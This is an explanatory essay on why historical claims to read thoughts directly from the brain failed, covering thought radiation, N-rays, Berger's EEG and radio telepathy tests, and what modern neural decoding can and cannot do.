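# Claims to read thoughts directly from the brain: why they were given up, and what they imply for decoding neural networks

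## What it would mean to read a thought from a brain

Direct reading is the idea that a brain signal already contains a thought in readable form, as a picture or a string of words, so a reader does not have to add anything to it. Scientists and newspapers have held versions of this idea since the 1880s. Some expected thoughts to leave the head as a kind of radiation, some hoped to read brain waves like handwriting, and others looked for whole images or word patterns stored in brain tissue. Researchers eventually gave up the idea.

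Researchers gave up claims to direct reading but kept decoding, which means inferring what a person saw, heard or intended from brain activity, using a model trained on examples. Decoders now produce pictures and sentences, and the press has long called this mind reading. Nature's *Reading Minds* (2013) collected some of the headlines, including advice from The Economist to "be afraid". In *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness*, a review of attempts to recover experience from brain recordings, Kolisnyk, Rankaduwa and colleagues (2026) consider the label harder to dismiss now. But people apply it to achievements of very different difficulty, few of which come close to the direct reading once claimed.

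### What the instruments pick up

When a person lies still and pictures a red bicycle, a great many of her nerve cells, or neurons, change their activity. Each cell carries its signal electrically. Charged atoms pass through channels in the cell's membrane and change the voltage across it, and if the voltage crosses a threshold, a brief pulse called an action potential runs down the cell's output fibre. The signal between cells is usually chemical. When the pulse reaches a synapse, a gap of 20 to 50 nanometres, it triggers the release of a substance that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A fast synapse takes 1 to 2 milliseconds to pass the signal on, according to *Communication Networks in the Brain* (Lovinger, 2008).

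No instrument outside the head records these pulses one by one. An action potential lasts about a millisecond, and neighbouring cells rarely fire closely enough together for their pulses to add up. *The Application of Electro- and Magneto-Encephalography in Tinnitus Research* explains that arriving signals also cause slower voltage changes in the receiving cell, which last tens or even hundreds of milliseconds and so have time to overlap and add up. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the resulting voltage changes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that the underlying currents produce just outside the head.

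EEG and MEG can detect activity only when tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons are active in step, according to *The brain timewise* (Hari and Parkkonen, 2015), and even then currents running in opposite directions partly cancel. Each sensor picks up a mixture of signals from several places at once. Both methods can time activity to the millisecond but are much less precise about its location. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* (Meyer-Baese, Watters and Keilholz, 2022) gives EEG a resolution of 10 to 20 millimetres. MEG resolves about 2 to 5 millimetres on the brain's surface, by the estimate in *Neuromagnetism "On the Cheap"*, but it has to detect fields of only a few hundred femtotesla (*A fully integrated whole-head helium OPM MEG*), roughly a hundred million times weaker than the Earth's.

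Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity indirectly, through blood. Blood flow rises near active neurons, and a scanner can track the change because haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. Meyer-Baese and colleagues write that in people this response typically peaks 5 to 6 seconds after the neural activity. The scanner measures it in small blocks of tissue called voxels, which are 3 to 4 millimetres across in ordinary machines and about half a millimetre in the strongest ones. So fMRI could show, to within a few millimetres, where blood flow changed some seconds after the woman began to picture her bicycle. EEG could show when the electrical activity changed, but the signal would be spread over a centimetre or two of scalp.

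Electrodes surgically placed inside brain tissue can pick up the action potentials of a single neuron, and electrodes in or on the brain have a signal about 100 times cleaner than scalp EEG, according to *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026). Few people will have an operation for the sake of an experiment, so most research on mental pictures relies on the scanner. *Brain Decoding* (2026), by Gallant Lab, a neuroscience group that has built many decoders, rules out remote or covert decoding with any existing technology and adds that a small head movement or a cough is enough to spoil the data.

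### Four achievements with one name

The least demanding form of mind reading is detecting that someone is thinking at all. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 2006 study in which Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a young woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her scans showed distinct responses to the two requests, similar to those of healthy volunteers. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, a later study at six centres, found such hidden responses in 60 of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands. If someone were asked to picture a red bicycle, a reliable difference between recordings of them picturing it and resting would be enough for detection, even if the recordings revealed nothing about bicycles.

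Tests for covert command-following can give false positives. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings from patients who had received no command. Three analyses gave positive results for between 14% and 23% of the patients. The researchers also caution that a real difference between imagery and rest may reflect engagement with a task rather than the imagery itself.

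Classification means choosing among a few options that the experimenter has fixed in advance, such as a bicycle, a face, a house or a dog. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to recover mental pictures, describes an experiment by Reddy and colleagues with four categories of object. A classifier named the imagined category correctly 50% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. This is good evidence that a scan holds some information about what a person imagines. But a classifier can only return one of its labels. If a person imagines a red bicycle, a classifier without the label "bicycle" will be wrong however clear the signal, and one with only object labels cannot report the colour. Classification can also convey an answer without anyone reading its meaning from the brain. Some unresponsive patients have answered questions by imagining tennis for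 yes and a walk through their home for no. The scanner distinguishes the two kinds of imagery, but the meaning "yes" comes from the agreement made beforehand.

Identification picks the correct item from a known set, which can be large. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from reconstruction, which produces a replica instead of selecting from a known set. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which participants memorised five artworks and a model identified, well above chance, which one they were recalling from a set that also included random photographs.

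A high identification score can still hide a coarse match, and the arithmetic is worth a moment. Suppose a decoder recovers only the category of a picture, and the test pictures fall into ten categories of equal size. Each trial pits the right picture against another drawn at random. Nine times in ten the other picture belongs to a different category and the decoder is right; one time in ten it belongs to the same category and the result is a coin toss. The expected score is

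0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95,

or 95%, from a decoder that could not tell the red bicycle from a blue one.

Reconstruction means producing a new picture or sentence meant to match what the person perceived or thought, so the output could be a red bicycle that nobody had put on a list. But the result can be hard to check. If the woman is recalling a photograph she memorised last week, researchers can compare the output with the photograph. If she made up a bicycle on hearing the words, there is no such photograph. *AVID* (2026) describes an imagined scene like this as having "no unique pixel level reference". In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, volunteers imagined scenes from captions alone and sketched them afterwards, which gives at least a rough record of what they imagined.

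Zhang and colleagues compared five published decoders on pictures that people had seen and then recalled, measuring how often human judges matched the output to the right image. Accuracy was between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points lower when people imagined the pictures from memory than when they looked at them. For pictures made up from a word or an idea, Zhang and colleagues found no study that had scored a reconstruction against an image. Decoding a red bicycle that someone simply thinks up therefore remains untested in the strict sense.

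### What direct reading takes for granted

Direct reading asks for more than a successful reconstruction. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The signal carries the content.
2. The content is in a legible form.
3. The form is the same in everyone.
4. The reader adds nothing.

A recording carries the content of a thought only if it differs between thinking of a red bicycle and thinking of a blue one. Neuroscientists generally assume that the brain differs in the two cases, since they take every mental process to have a physical basis. The recording may not preserve that difference, and how much detail it keeps has to be tested for each instrument. Gallant Lab points out that fMRI loses much of the information in the underlying neural activity, and that its readings shift from trial to trial with blood pressure and breathing. The evidence on decoding imagined objects from EEG is mixed. Zhang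 and colleagues cite studies that succeeded using rhythmic activity at the back of the head, and one that found no decoding above chance at any moment.

A signal can carry content that an observer can't read from it. The groove of a gramophone record holds a song, but nobody can hum the tune from looking at the groove. If a recording of brain activity were legible, an observer could make out a bicycle, or the word "bicycle", in it without first collecting examples of which recording goes with which thought. Decoders need those examples. Scientific American's *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan* reports that the brain data behind one well-known image decoder came from volunteers who each viewed 10,000 pictures over a year. The number of examples suggests how little a person could make out by inspecting the raw scans.

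Strangers can read each other's writing because they use the same written language. If bicycles produced the same pattern in every brain, one dictionary would work for everyone, including people whose brains had never been recorded. But for that image decoder, each model needed a single person's data. "Everybody's brain is really different," the neuroscientist Lynn Le told Scientific American. Later methods have reduced this problem considerably. Zhang and colleagues describe mathematical transforms that map different people's activity into a common space, in some cases even when the people have not seen the same pictures, but the mapping still has to be learned. Alignment may also be unable to remove some differences. The review discusses a study by Chang and colleagues of people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental pictures at will. Researchers could decode what these people were trying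 to imagine from their visual cortex, but the patterns did not match those for seeing the same things, as they did in other participants.

The claim that the reader adds nothing is about the apparatus. Every modern decoder has a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs before it receives any brain data, based for example on which sentences are common. Kolisnyk and colleagues describe a speech implant for a paralysed man with a vocabulary of 50 words. It got 60.5% of words wrong from neural data alone and 25.6% wrong with the help of a language model. This is plainly a gain for the patient, and some of it came from the statistics of English. The issue is sharper with image generators. One trained on billions of captioned photographs can draw spokes, pedals and a saddle from a faint hint of "bicycle", and the finished picture doesn't show whether the woman had imagined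 any spokes.

Direct reading needs all four assumptions, while decoding needs only that the signal carry some content and that one person's brain respond fairly consistently from day to day. Researchers can train a decoder on signals that aren't legible in themselves, use a separate model for each person, and openly rely on a prior. A working decoder is therefore not evidence that direct reading is possible. The historical views of thought as radiation, script, stored pictures and word patterns relied on the four assumptions to different degrees, so each view should be judged by which assumptions it required and which of those failed.

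The same test applies to artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. Such a network works in stages, called layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input. Researchers can copy the activation for the words "red bicycle" exactly, without having to measure through a skull, and they have begun to train language models to describe activations in English.

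### Timeline

- **1875:** The British surgeon Richard Caton measures electricity from the brains of rabbits and monkeys.
- **1882:** The English writer Frederic Myers coins "telepathy" for the supposed passing of thoughts between minds without the known senses.
- **1903–1904:** French scientists report "N-rays", which some of them trace to the working brain.
- **1929:** The German psychiatrist Hans Berger publishes the first human EEG. Edgar Adrian and Bryan Matthews confirm his finding five years later, in the account of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, *The Hidden Beginnings of EEG Research* (2026).
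- **1930s–1950s:** The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulates the exposed brains of waking patients, some of whom report remembered scenes.
- **1968:** David Cohen demonstrates MEG, a date given in *Movement Related Beta-Band Modulation with OPM-MEG*.
- **1973:** Jacques Vidal coins the term "brain-computer interface".
- **1990s:** Researchers develop fMRI.
- **2006:** Owen and colleagues detect a response to commands in a patient diagnosed as vegetative.
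- **2008:** Kendrick Kay and colleagues use fMRI to identify which natural photograph a person is viewing.
- **2022:** Yu Takagi and a colleague in Japan connect fMRI data to the image generator Stable Diffusion.
- **2025:** Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, turns the brain activity of people watching or recalling videos into written descriptions.
- **2026:** Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, present a decoder built to carry over from seen pictures to imagined ones.

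## Thought as radiation that leaves the head

From the 1840s, the electric telegraph let people send messages without a messenger. *Brain Waves, A Cultural History* (Shure, 2018) describes how writers soon extended the idea to minds. Physiologists were measuring electrical impulses in nerves while engineers strung telegraph wires across countries, and the nerves and wires looked alike. The American geologist Edward Hitchcock argued in a lecture published in 1854 that every thought leaves an electrical trace on the whole material universe, and that some other kind of being might read it like telegraph code. He doubted that living people could read it, partly because of their sins.

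James Knowles, a London architect, proposed a mechanism in a letter to The Spectator in January 1869. He reasoned that brain activity changes the brain's chemistry, and that a chemical change probably has an electrical effect. Physicists of the time believed that light was a wave in the ether, a thin medium that filled all space, including the gaps inside solid bodies. Knowles inferred that any movement in the brain must also make waves in the ether. He called these "brain-waves" and supposed that they varied with the thought, as a voice varies with the speaker's mood. A sensitive brain might take an impression from them as photographic paper does from light. He expected only "dim portraits of thoughts" to get through, conveying feelings more than sentences.

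Frederic Myers, a founder of the Society for Psychical Research in London, coined the word "telepathy" 13 years later. His definition did not specify what carried the thoughts, which allowed many people to believe in telepathy without believing in brain waves.

Physics then made the idea of a carrier for thought more plausible. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected electromagnetic waves in the late 1880s. On 1 March 1892 the electrical engineer Edwin Houston lectured on "Cerebral Radiation" at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia and proposed that waves from one brain could carry its thoughts to another. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and Guglielmo Marconi began sending wireless signals the same year. By 1899 Knowles felt encouraged enough to publish his theory again.

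This was a reasonable conjecture for someone who had just seen these discoveries made. Brains are electrically active, changing currents produce electromagnetic waves, and X-rays had shown that an unsuspected radiation could pass through flesh. In an 1897 article that Shure quotes, Houston called it very improbable that the brain could act without disturbing the ether. He said the only question was how intense the waves were and whether they could awaken a thought in another brain, but he had no figure for their intensity.

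### Photographic plates and glowing screens

Some investigators tried to record the radiation with instruments. In the 1890s, the French physician Hippolyte Baraduc held photographic plates near people's heads and hands and interpreted the clouds and streaks that appeared as traces of their emotions. Louis Darget, a French army officer, looked for recognizable pictures. He believed one plate showed a bottle he had been concentrating on and another, held over his sleeping wife's forehead, showed an eagle from her dream.

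This was the most literal form of direct reading, since a thought of a bottle was expected to produce an image shaped like a bottle. But without a lens or a pinhole, a plate held near a glowing object does not record a picture of it, because radiation from each point of the object spreads over the whole plate and fogs it. The fog also had ordinary causes. Adrien Guébhard, a French physicist, produced similar halos by resting warm objects on plates in an unstirred bath of developer. A hopeful viewer could find a bottle or an eagle in a plate's random blotches.

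N-rays misled better-equipped people. René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy, announced them in 1903 and named them after his city. Observers detected them by eye, watching a faint spark or a weakly glowing screen in a dark room and judging whether it became slightly brighter. Blondlot's colleague Augustin Charpentier soon reported that the screen brightened near active muscles and nerves, and over the brain's speech area when a person talked. Borck notes in *Brainwaves* that some writers came to imagine such rays acting directly from one brain on another.

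The American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy in 1904 and described what he saw in a letter to Nature. Blondlot's apparatus used an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum, and the observer read off the positions at which the detector brightened. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer went on reporting the same positions. In another demonstration, a steel file held near the eyes supposedly gave off rays that sharpened a person's view of a dimly lit clock. Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood, and the improvement remained. The readings did not depend on the parts meant to produce them, so they must have come from the observers, who were straining to see tiny changes at the limit of vision and knew what they ought to find. Interest in N-rays and in Charpentier's brain emissions collapsed soon afterwards outside France.

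### Berger's accident and the search for psychic energy

Hans Berger, who later recorded the first human EEG, came to brain research through an experience that he took for telepathy. *The History of EEG Hans Berger* (La Vaque, 1999) gives the fullest account. Berger was a volunteer in the German army, not yet 20, when his horse stumbled during an exercise and threw him down a slope into the path of a heavy gun drawn by six horses. He was certain he would die, but narrowly escaped. That evening a telegram arrived from his father asking if he was well. Berger's older sister had told their parents that she knew he had had an accident, and had insisted that they ask. Most accounts, including La Vaque's, date this to the spring of 1893, though some give 1892.

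Berger had planned a career in science, probably astronomy, but turned to medicine and psychiatry. He did not publish the story until 1940, when he called it "spontaneous telepathy" in which his sister had "acted as the receiver". There is no particular reason to doubt that the telegram came. The difficulty is to know how surprising it was. Suppose that 100,000 young men each have one brush with death, and that each has a sister who is seized by a groundless fear for him one day in every ten years. Ten years have about 3,650 days, so the fear will fall on the right day for

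100,000 ÷ 3,650 ≈ 27

of them by coincidence alone. Those 27 families will tell the story for the rest of their lives. Nobody collects the telegrams that found the brother in good health.

Berger responded by looking for something he could measure. He accepted that energy is never created or destroyed, but he also believed that thoughts are real causes and more than a by-product of nerve cells. To reconcile these beliefs, he supposed that the brain converts some of its energy into a special form, psychic energy, which he abbreviated to "P.E." Borck places this idea among several energy theories of the mind current around 1900, including one by the Leipzig chemist Wilhelm Ostwald.

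If psychic energy existed, it had to show up in the brain's energy budget:

energy released = heat + physical work of the nerve cells + psychic energy.

To account for the brain's energy, Berger ordered a long, thin thermometer readable to a hundredth of a degree. He inserted it into the brains of patients whose doctors had already decided on a brain puncture for medical reasons, then gave them problems to solve or fired a revolver to alarm them. Brain temperature rose, and a physicist colleague helped him calculate from the readings that mental effort used an extra 50,031,000 ergs a minute (about 5 joules a minute, or less than a tenth of a watt). Berger assigned roughly 40% of this to heat. The remaining 3 joules a minute had to cover both the physical work of the cells and the psychic energy, and he could not separate the two. In his 1910 book he admitted that he could not give even an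 approximate figure for psychic energy. He had only an upper limit, which was equally compatible with there being no psychic energy. A Viennese reviewer, Arnold Durig, suspected that even the temperature changes were chance variations.

The theory also made Berger overlook evidence. Later in 1910, he and the physiologist Hans Stübel recorded electrical currents from the brains of dogs. The string of their instrument trembled continually, but Berger expected a large deflection whenever a dog saw a light or felt a touch on its paw. When none came, he judged all ten trials failures. In Borck's reading, Berger had very probably seen the spontaneous rhythms that later made him famous, and discarded them because they did not behave as he expected psychic energy to.

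### The brain as a radio set

Broadcasting revived the radiation theory in the 1920s by giving millions of people a receiver at home. In July 1928 the German radio magazine Funkschau (1928) published speculation about amplifying the mixture of frequencies that accompanies thinking and feeding it into a second brain. The second person would be forced to think exactly the same thing, and a volume control would set how strongly. The idea assumes that every brain uses the same signals for the same thoughts.

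Ferdinando Cazzamalli, a psychiatrist at the University of Rome, claimed to have detected the waves. He placed people in a testing chamber with a radio-wave detector and reported in 1925 that some brains caused interference. He got his best results from Irma Maggi, a medium he had discovered, and weaker effects from psychiatric patients. The report started an argument that lasted for years, and in 1933 a Roman newspaper was still presenting him as Berger's forerunner.

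Interference in a radio receiver is poor evidence of radiation from a brain. The human body conducts electricity, and receivers of that period could howl or drift out of tune when someone moved a hand near them. A restless medium would therefore disturb the receiver more than a calm one, whatever she was thinking. A radio signal also needs a source that oscillates hundreds of thousands or millions of times a second, while a nerve cell's pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. Even if Cazzamalli had been right about the waves, he would have detected only that a brain was excited, and he had no method for extracting a thought from the interference.

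The American novelist Upton Sinclair did look for the content of thoughts. His *Mental Radio* (1930) reports three years of experiments in which he made simple drawings and his wife, Mary Craig Sinclair, tried to reproduce them without seeing them. He asked, "Why may there not be such a thing as brain radio?" (quoted in Hackshaw's *Electrified Thoughts*, 2007). Albert Einstein wrote a preface vouching for Sinclair's good faith. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Sinclair Telepathy Experiments*, Sinclair counted 65 of the 290 drawings as successes and 155 as partial successes, which leaves 70 failures.

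Even if everyone acted in good faith, those numbers are hard to interpret, because a free drawing has no known chance of being right, unlike a guess at one card in five. A married couple share a house, familiar objects and years of conversation, so both may think of a chair or a goat on the same afternoon. More than half the results were partial successes, and a judge who sees both drawings side by side can nearly always find a shared curve. Critics also raised the possibility of information leaks and selective reporting. Walter Prince, a psychical researcher who re-examined the material, concluded that the matches went far beyond chance, but Hackshaw finds the design too weak to show that. A fairer test would shuffle the drawings and ask someone who does not know the pairs to match them, which would give a chance rate for comparison.

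### The Berlin broadcast of 1927

By then experimenters had already tested telepathy on radio listeners. In February 1927 the physicist Oliver Lodge led a BBC test in which six people sat in a locked room in London and concentrated on a series of objects while listeners tried to name them. The newspaper report *Mass Telepathy Test* dwells on the precautions of disconnecting the telephone and fixing the window shut. These measures stopped information leaking out of the room but could not control for the listeners' guessing habits.

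The Berlin test on 16 October that year had a better design. Alexander Herzberg and Count Georg von Arco, who both doubted telepathy, broadcast "an hour of telepathy". Arco sat in a separate room, drew a number by lot and looked at it with full attention for two and a half minutes. Listeners were to stay passive, notice which number came to mind and write it on a form printed in the programme magazine. Within a week, 4,563 people aged 10 to 77 had posted answers from all over Germany.

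The organisers deceived the listeners by saying they would run the same experiment twice, first for people whose surnames began with A to K and then for those from L to Z. But Arco sent numbers only for the second group. Any hits in the A to K group therefore had to come from chance and guessing habits, and if telepathy worked, the L to Z group should have scored higher. To keep up the pretence, an article in the programme magazine described telepathy as scientifically explicable and the test as a search for "thought waves" in the ether. At least a third of the L to Z listeners admitted that they had started trying before their turn, during the first six trials.

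Every trial produced more hits than the probability calculation predicted, and the largest number came in the control trials, when there was nothing to receive. Exceeding the predicted number was therefore not evidence that thoughts had been received. Borck, drawing on Herzberg's 1928 report, treats the episode as a game of hide-and-seek between experimenters and public.

The calculation assumed that people who are guessing choose all numbers equally often, and they do not. Suppose that the target is a digit from 0 to 9, that 2,000 people guess, and that 20% of them like the number 7. If the draw produces a 7, the hit rate will be 20% where the simple calculation predicts 10%. With 2,000 independent guesses the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

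√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7 percentage points. The result is then 15 standard errors above expectation, and a believer could quote astronomical odds against it. The mistake is to treat the guesses as independent. All 2,000 people share one target, so one lucky draw rewards all of them together. If the draw produces an unpopular digit instead, they all miss together. Over a great many draws these effects cancel, but an evening's broadcast has time for only a few, and extra listeners do not make up for the shortage.

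Herzberg and Arco's control group exposed the problem because its members had the same habits but no sender. Without that group, the surplus among the L to Z listeners would have looked like evidence of telepathy. But a higher score for L to Z than for the control group would not have established telepathy either, since different numbers were drawn for the two groups and Arco might have drawn more popular numbers for L to Z.

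The same lesson came from a larger American test in 1937, when Eugene McDonald, the head of Zenith Radio and a believer in thought transference, sponsored a Sunday-night radio series on extrasensory perception. Zenith dealers promoted it by handing out free packs of special cards, according to Science Friday's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior*. Ten senders in Chicago concentrated on items selected by a roulette wheel, and about 100,000 listeners sent in 1,250,000 replies, according to Time's *Radio*. The psychologist Louis Goodfellow, who helped run the tests, attributed the high scores to the patterns people prefer when they try to be random. For example, few people guess the same symbol five times in a row, although the wheel is as likely to produce that as any other sequence of five.

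Wood's removal of the prism and the Berlin control trials are early examples of a null-signal control, in which the experimenter removes the signal and checks how much of the result remains. In both cases, the entire result remained.

### How strong the signal could be

Houston's question about intensity now has an answer. The most prominent rhythm in the human EEG runs at about 10 cycles a second. An electromagnetic wave travels 300,000 kilometres in a second, so the length of one wave is

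300,000 km ÷ 10 = 30,000 km,

more than twice the diameter of the Earth. An efficient antenna is usually at least a quarter of a wavelength long, which here means 7,500 kilometres. A head is about 20 centimetres across. For many years the US Navy signalled to submerged submarines at 76 cycles a second, using antenna lines tens of kilometres long. They radiated only a few watts, and a three-letter code group took about a quarter of an hour to send.

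For an antenna much shorter than its wavelength, the radiated power in watts is approximately

P = 40π² × (I × L ÷ λ)²,

where I is the peak current in amperes, L the length over which it flows and λ the wavelength, both in metres. A generous round figure for I × L in a strong brain rhythm is one ten-millionth of an ampere-metre. Dividing by 30 million metres, squaring and multiplying gives about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ watts. The brain itself runs on about 20 watts. If a sister's brain somehow caught every bit of her brother's radiation for a full second, it would gain about a millionth of the energy that a single molecule in her head already has from random thermal motion. Tuning would not rescue the message, because a tuned receiver responds to noise at the same frequency too.

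The brain also produces a magnetic field that does not radiate away, which MEG measures close to the head. A strong brain rhythm produces a field of about a trillionth of a tesla (10⁻¹² T) just outside the scalp, some 10 centimetres from the middle of the head. The Earth's field is about 50 million times stronger (5 × 10⁻⁵ T). Further out, the brain's field falls with the cube of the distance from the middle of the head, so at 1 metre it is about a thousand times weaker than at the scalp.

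| Distance from the middle of the head | Field from the brain | How many times weaker than the Earth's field |
|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 10⁻¹² T | 50 million |
| 1 metre | 10⁻¹⁵ T | 50 billion |
| 10 metres | 10⁻¹⁸ T | 50 trillion |
| 100 kilometres | 10⁻³⁰ T | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Even if a brain responded only to changing magnetic fields, and so was unaffected by the Earth's nearly steady one, it would still be exposed to many others. Lightning around the world constantly produces a magnetic field that oscillates near 8 cycles a second, close to the brain's own rhythm, with a strength of very roughly a trillionth of a tesla. That is about as strong as the brain's field at the scalp, and a billion billion times stronger than the brain's field at 100 kilometres. Passing cars and house wiring add far more.

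Berger, too, rejected his waves as a carrier of telepathy after considering the idea, according to Scientific American's *The Forgotten History of the Discovery of Human Brainwaves*. Science News' *How Hans Berger’s quest for telepathy spurred modern brain science* reports that he wrote late in life that the waves could not have travelled far enough to reach his sister. He still believed in telepathy.

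### Could there be an unknown carrier?

Many people have taken Berger's way out, and there is a respectable argument for it. William Crookes, the chemist who discovered thallium and later studied mediums, made it in 1870 in response to Michael Faraday's advice that researchers should begin with clear ideas of what is naturally possible. Crookes called this circular, because outside mathematics nobody can say what is impossible "till we know everything". X-rays, discovered 25 years later, seemed to prove him right. Crookes knew that ordinary waves weaken with distance, but suggested in 1897 that intense thought directed at a sympathetic person might travel without loss.

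Crookes was right that ignorance of a mechanism is no reason to refuse to look. But when a new radiation is real, other researchers can confirm it, as they did with X-rays. Within weeks, laboratories in several countries were making X-ray photographs, the images did not depend on who was watching, and physicists could measure how far the rays penetrated wood, bone and lead. N-rays never passed such tests, and neither has any proposed carrier of thought.

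A carrier of thought would also have to pass through skulls, walls and a hundred kilometres of air and hills, yet act strongly enough on a few ounces of brain tissue to change what a person thinks. These properties are hard to combine. Neutrinos can pass through the whole Earth because they hardly interact with matter, which is also why physicists need detectors holding thousands of tonnes of material to catch a few. Brains consist of the same kinds of atoms as laboratory instruments, so anything that reliably affects brains should be detectable with instruments. A believer can always add that the carrier affects only living brains, and only those in sympathy, but then the idea makes no prediction that a physical test could check.

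Parapsychologists still claim, on statistical grounds, that telepathy happens, whatever carries it. Their best-known method is the ganzfeld experiment, in which a receiver relaxes in uniform light and sound while a sender looks at a picture or film clip. The receiver then tries to pick it out from a set of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. *Ein Experiment mit „verborgener“ Ganzfeld-Telepathie* (Puetz, 2008) reports a version in which the participants did not know they were in a telepathy test. They chose the right clip more often than expected, with a p-value of .039, meaning that chance alone would do at least as well about once in 26 such experiments. A second analysis, using the participants' rankings of all four clips, found no significant effect. One positive result out of two, with a p-value of that size, is weak evidence for something that would overturn a good deal of physics.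 Even if the effect were real, the participants would only be picking the right clip out of four slightly more often than by guessing, which is far from receiving a thought.

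## Brain waves as a script to be deciphered

Hans Berger's waves were too weak to carry a thought to another person, but he could record them on paper. A specialist who had learned their signs might then read the curve as a telegraph clerk read Morse. German newspapers called the curve "brain script". Such a script had to contain the thought, and its signs had to mean the same in everyone. It could take work to decipher, but after that a reader should not have to add anything.

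### What Berger recorded

In the late nineteenth century the Viennese physiologist Ernst Fleischl von Marxow, who had measured currents in the brains of animals, wrote that electrodes on the scalp might one day pick up the currents of a person's own mental acts. Berger tried this in 1920 with a medical student who had almost no hair, and found nothing. On 6 July 1924, with electrodes on the head of a 17-year-old patient, he saw the string of his galvanometer, an instrument for measuring small currents, tremble steadily. A surgeon had removed part of the patient's skull because of a suspected tumour.

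Five years later, Berger's *Über das Elektrenkephalogramm des Menschen* (1929) reported 506 curves from 38 people with gaps in their skulls and 231 from 14 healthy volunteers, most of whom worked at his clinic. He favoured bald men because hair kept the electrodes from making good contact.

He distinguished two kinds of wave. The larger ones lasted about 90 thousandths of a second, so 10 or 11 occurred each second, and the smaller ones lasted about 35 thousandths. Even the larger waves measured at most 0.0002 volts, about 1/7,500 of the voltage of a torch battery. In 1930 he named the larger waves alpha and the smaller ones beta.

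The alpha rhythm was clearest when a person lay in the dark with closed eyes and nothing to think about. When the person opened their eyes, smaller and faster waves replaced it, at 14 to 30 a second according to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*. Berger suspected in 1929 that mental arithmetic had a similar effect. By his second report, in 1930, he had repeatedly seen the alpha waves shrink when people calculated, read or attended to a sound or a touch.

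Many things other than a brain can make a sensitive galvanometer tremble, and Berger spent much of his first report trying to rule them out:

- **The heart.** He recorded the heartbeat alongside the brain waves and found that the two did not coincide. In a dog whose heart and breathing he had stopped almost completely, the waves continued through the long pauses between beats.
- **Blood vessels.** He inhaled amyl nitrite, a drug that widens them, until he felt his temples throb. The waves did not grow.
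- **Skin.** He took recordings from the arm and along his own shinbone. Neither produced the same waves.
- **Muscles.** Rapid blinking produced waves of 160 to 180 thousandths of a second, and chewing and frowning produced much longer ones, so none of them matched the alpha rhythm.
- **Stray currents.** He ran a second galvanometer at full sensitivity beside the first, and it drew a straight line.

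He also compared the two sides of the head in people with a gap in the skull on one side. The waves were stronger over the gap, as expected if they came from the brain. If they had come from twitching muscles, they should have been at least as strong on the side that had not been operated on.

None of these checks is conclusive alone, but the predictions of each rival explanation failed. Berger admitted that he could not tell whether the current arose in the cortex (the brain's outer layer) or deeper down. He also knew that mental effort changes the electrical behaviour of the skin, and that this change could flatten the large waves and be mistaken for a direct effect of thinking. So in 1929 he declined to give a firm answer about the effect of thought.

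### Why a script seemed likely

The electrocardiogram was a respectable precedent for the hope of reading these curves. It was also a wavy line recorded from the skin, and doctors had learned which part matched each stage of the heartbeat and how disease changed the line. Berger named his electroencephalogram after it and hoped for a similar diagnostic tool.

Physiologists had also been using instruments to record the body's activity as curves for decades. Borck, in *Media, Technology, and the Electric Unconsciousness in the 20th Century*, connects brain script with the French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, who promised that recording instruments would let natural phenomena write in their own language. In the 1920s Edgar Adrian worked out part of a real nerve code when he found that a single sensory nerve fibre signals a stronger stimulus by sending more pulses per second. His finding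 made it reasonable to look for a code in the brain as well.

An observer in another room, seeing only the EEG curve, could tell when someone began a sum and when he finished it. The curve showed only when he was calculating, but nobody had detected that before from the electricity of a human brain. An optimist could reasonably expect better instruments to show what the sum was. After all, no scholar could read Egyptian hieroglyphs in 1800, and 25 years later some could. But they had the Rosetta Stone, which gave the same text in Greek. In 1930 nobody had a collection of brain recordings matched with thoughts, or a machine that could have learned from one.

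### The summer of 1930

Berger's first report attracted little notice outside his field. On 28 June 1930 he published a short popular account in Medizinische Welt, a medical weekly, and by the first week of August newspapers across Germany had reported on it. The headlines Borck collected included "The Electrical Thought-Reader", "The Machine That Reads Thoughts" and "The Zig-Zag Curve of the Human Mind". A Düsseldorf newspaper wrote that the curves were secret signs today, that tomorrow they might reveal illnesses of the mind and brain, and that the day after that people might exchange "personal correspondence in brain script".

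The word "script" conflated two ideas. Borck points out that people took the waves both for the language of the brain's cells and for "our" language, the one in which a person thinks and feels. The recordings gave some support to the first idea, since the waves evidently came from nerve cells and changed with their activity, but none to the second. A language used between cells need not contain anything that corresponds to a word, any more than the electrical signals inside a telephone exchange correspond to the callers' opinions.

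Readers wrote to Berger to suggest uses for the EEG. A cavalry school wanted to determine a horse's temperament, a coffee company hoped for evidence in favour of its decaffeinated brand, and a graphologist proposed to compare people's brain waves with their handwriting. The request closest to what the alpha rhythm could show came from a chair manufacturer, who asked whether the EEG could prove that his new recliner was relaxing.

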